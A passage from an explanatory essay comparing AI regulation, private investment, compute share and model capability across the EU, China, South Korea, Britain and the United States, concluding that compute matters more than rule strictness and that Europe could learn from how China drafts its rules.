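California's law has not visibly driven frontier developers away, though it is less than a year old. The United States had built its lead before any of these laws applied, so its success is weak evidence that frontier AI can develop under binding rules. China is a better test because its rules came first.

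### The five compared

The table uses the investment and compute figures given earlier. The Korean investment figure, also from Stanford HAI, is for 2024.

| | Binding AI rules | Private AI investment, 2025 | Share of world AI compute, 2026 | Best domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | At most $15 billion | About 5% for Europe | Mistral's, behind Motif's in August 2026 |
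| China | Several national regulations, with registration before public release | $12.4 billion, plus large state funds | At most 20% | Strongest open-weight models, but behind the American frontier |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, with most fines postponed | About $1.3 billion (2024) | No comparable figure | Motif 3, tenth in the world in August 2026 |
| Britain | No general AI law, but a version of the GDPR | $5.9 billion | No separate figure | None near the frontier under British ownership |
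| United States | State laws for large developers | $285.9 billion | About 75% | Frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |

China has stricter AI rules than Britain but ranks higher on model capability, which suggests that strict rules are not the main obstacle to strong models. Compute fits the results better, since the two countries with the most compute have the best models. Private investment alone fits less well, because South Korea had a fraction of the EU's and still produced a higher-scoring model. Concentrated state support may have helped South Korea, though Motif's engineers deserve much of the credit.

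Five cases can't isolate the effect of a law. China might have caught up sooner without its testing rules, and the companies that abandoned generative AI in 2023 might have built something valuable. Europe also couldn't expect China's results from equally demanding rules. It has no technology company as large as Alibaba to pay for both compliance and training, and it doesn't shut American chatbots out of its market. A Chinese developer that waited three months for approval still had hundreds of millions of potential customers whom OpenAI couldn't easily reach. A European developer would lose some potential customers to American competitors while it waited.

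Europe could learn more from how China writes its AI rules than from what the rules require. Sheehan describes a series of narrow regulations, each building on the last, with details in technical standards that companies help to write. Regulators who barely understood algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with developers, which made enforcement more reasonable. By early 2024, about six months after the law took effect, Chinese chatbot companies knew how many questions their models had to answer acceptably. European makers of hiring software were still waiting for similarly specific requirements in December 2026.
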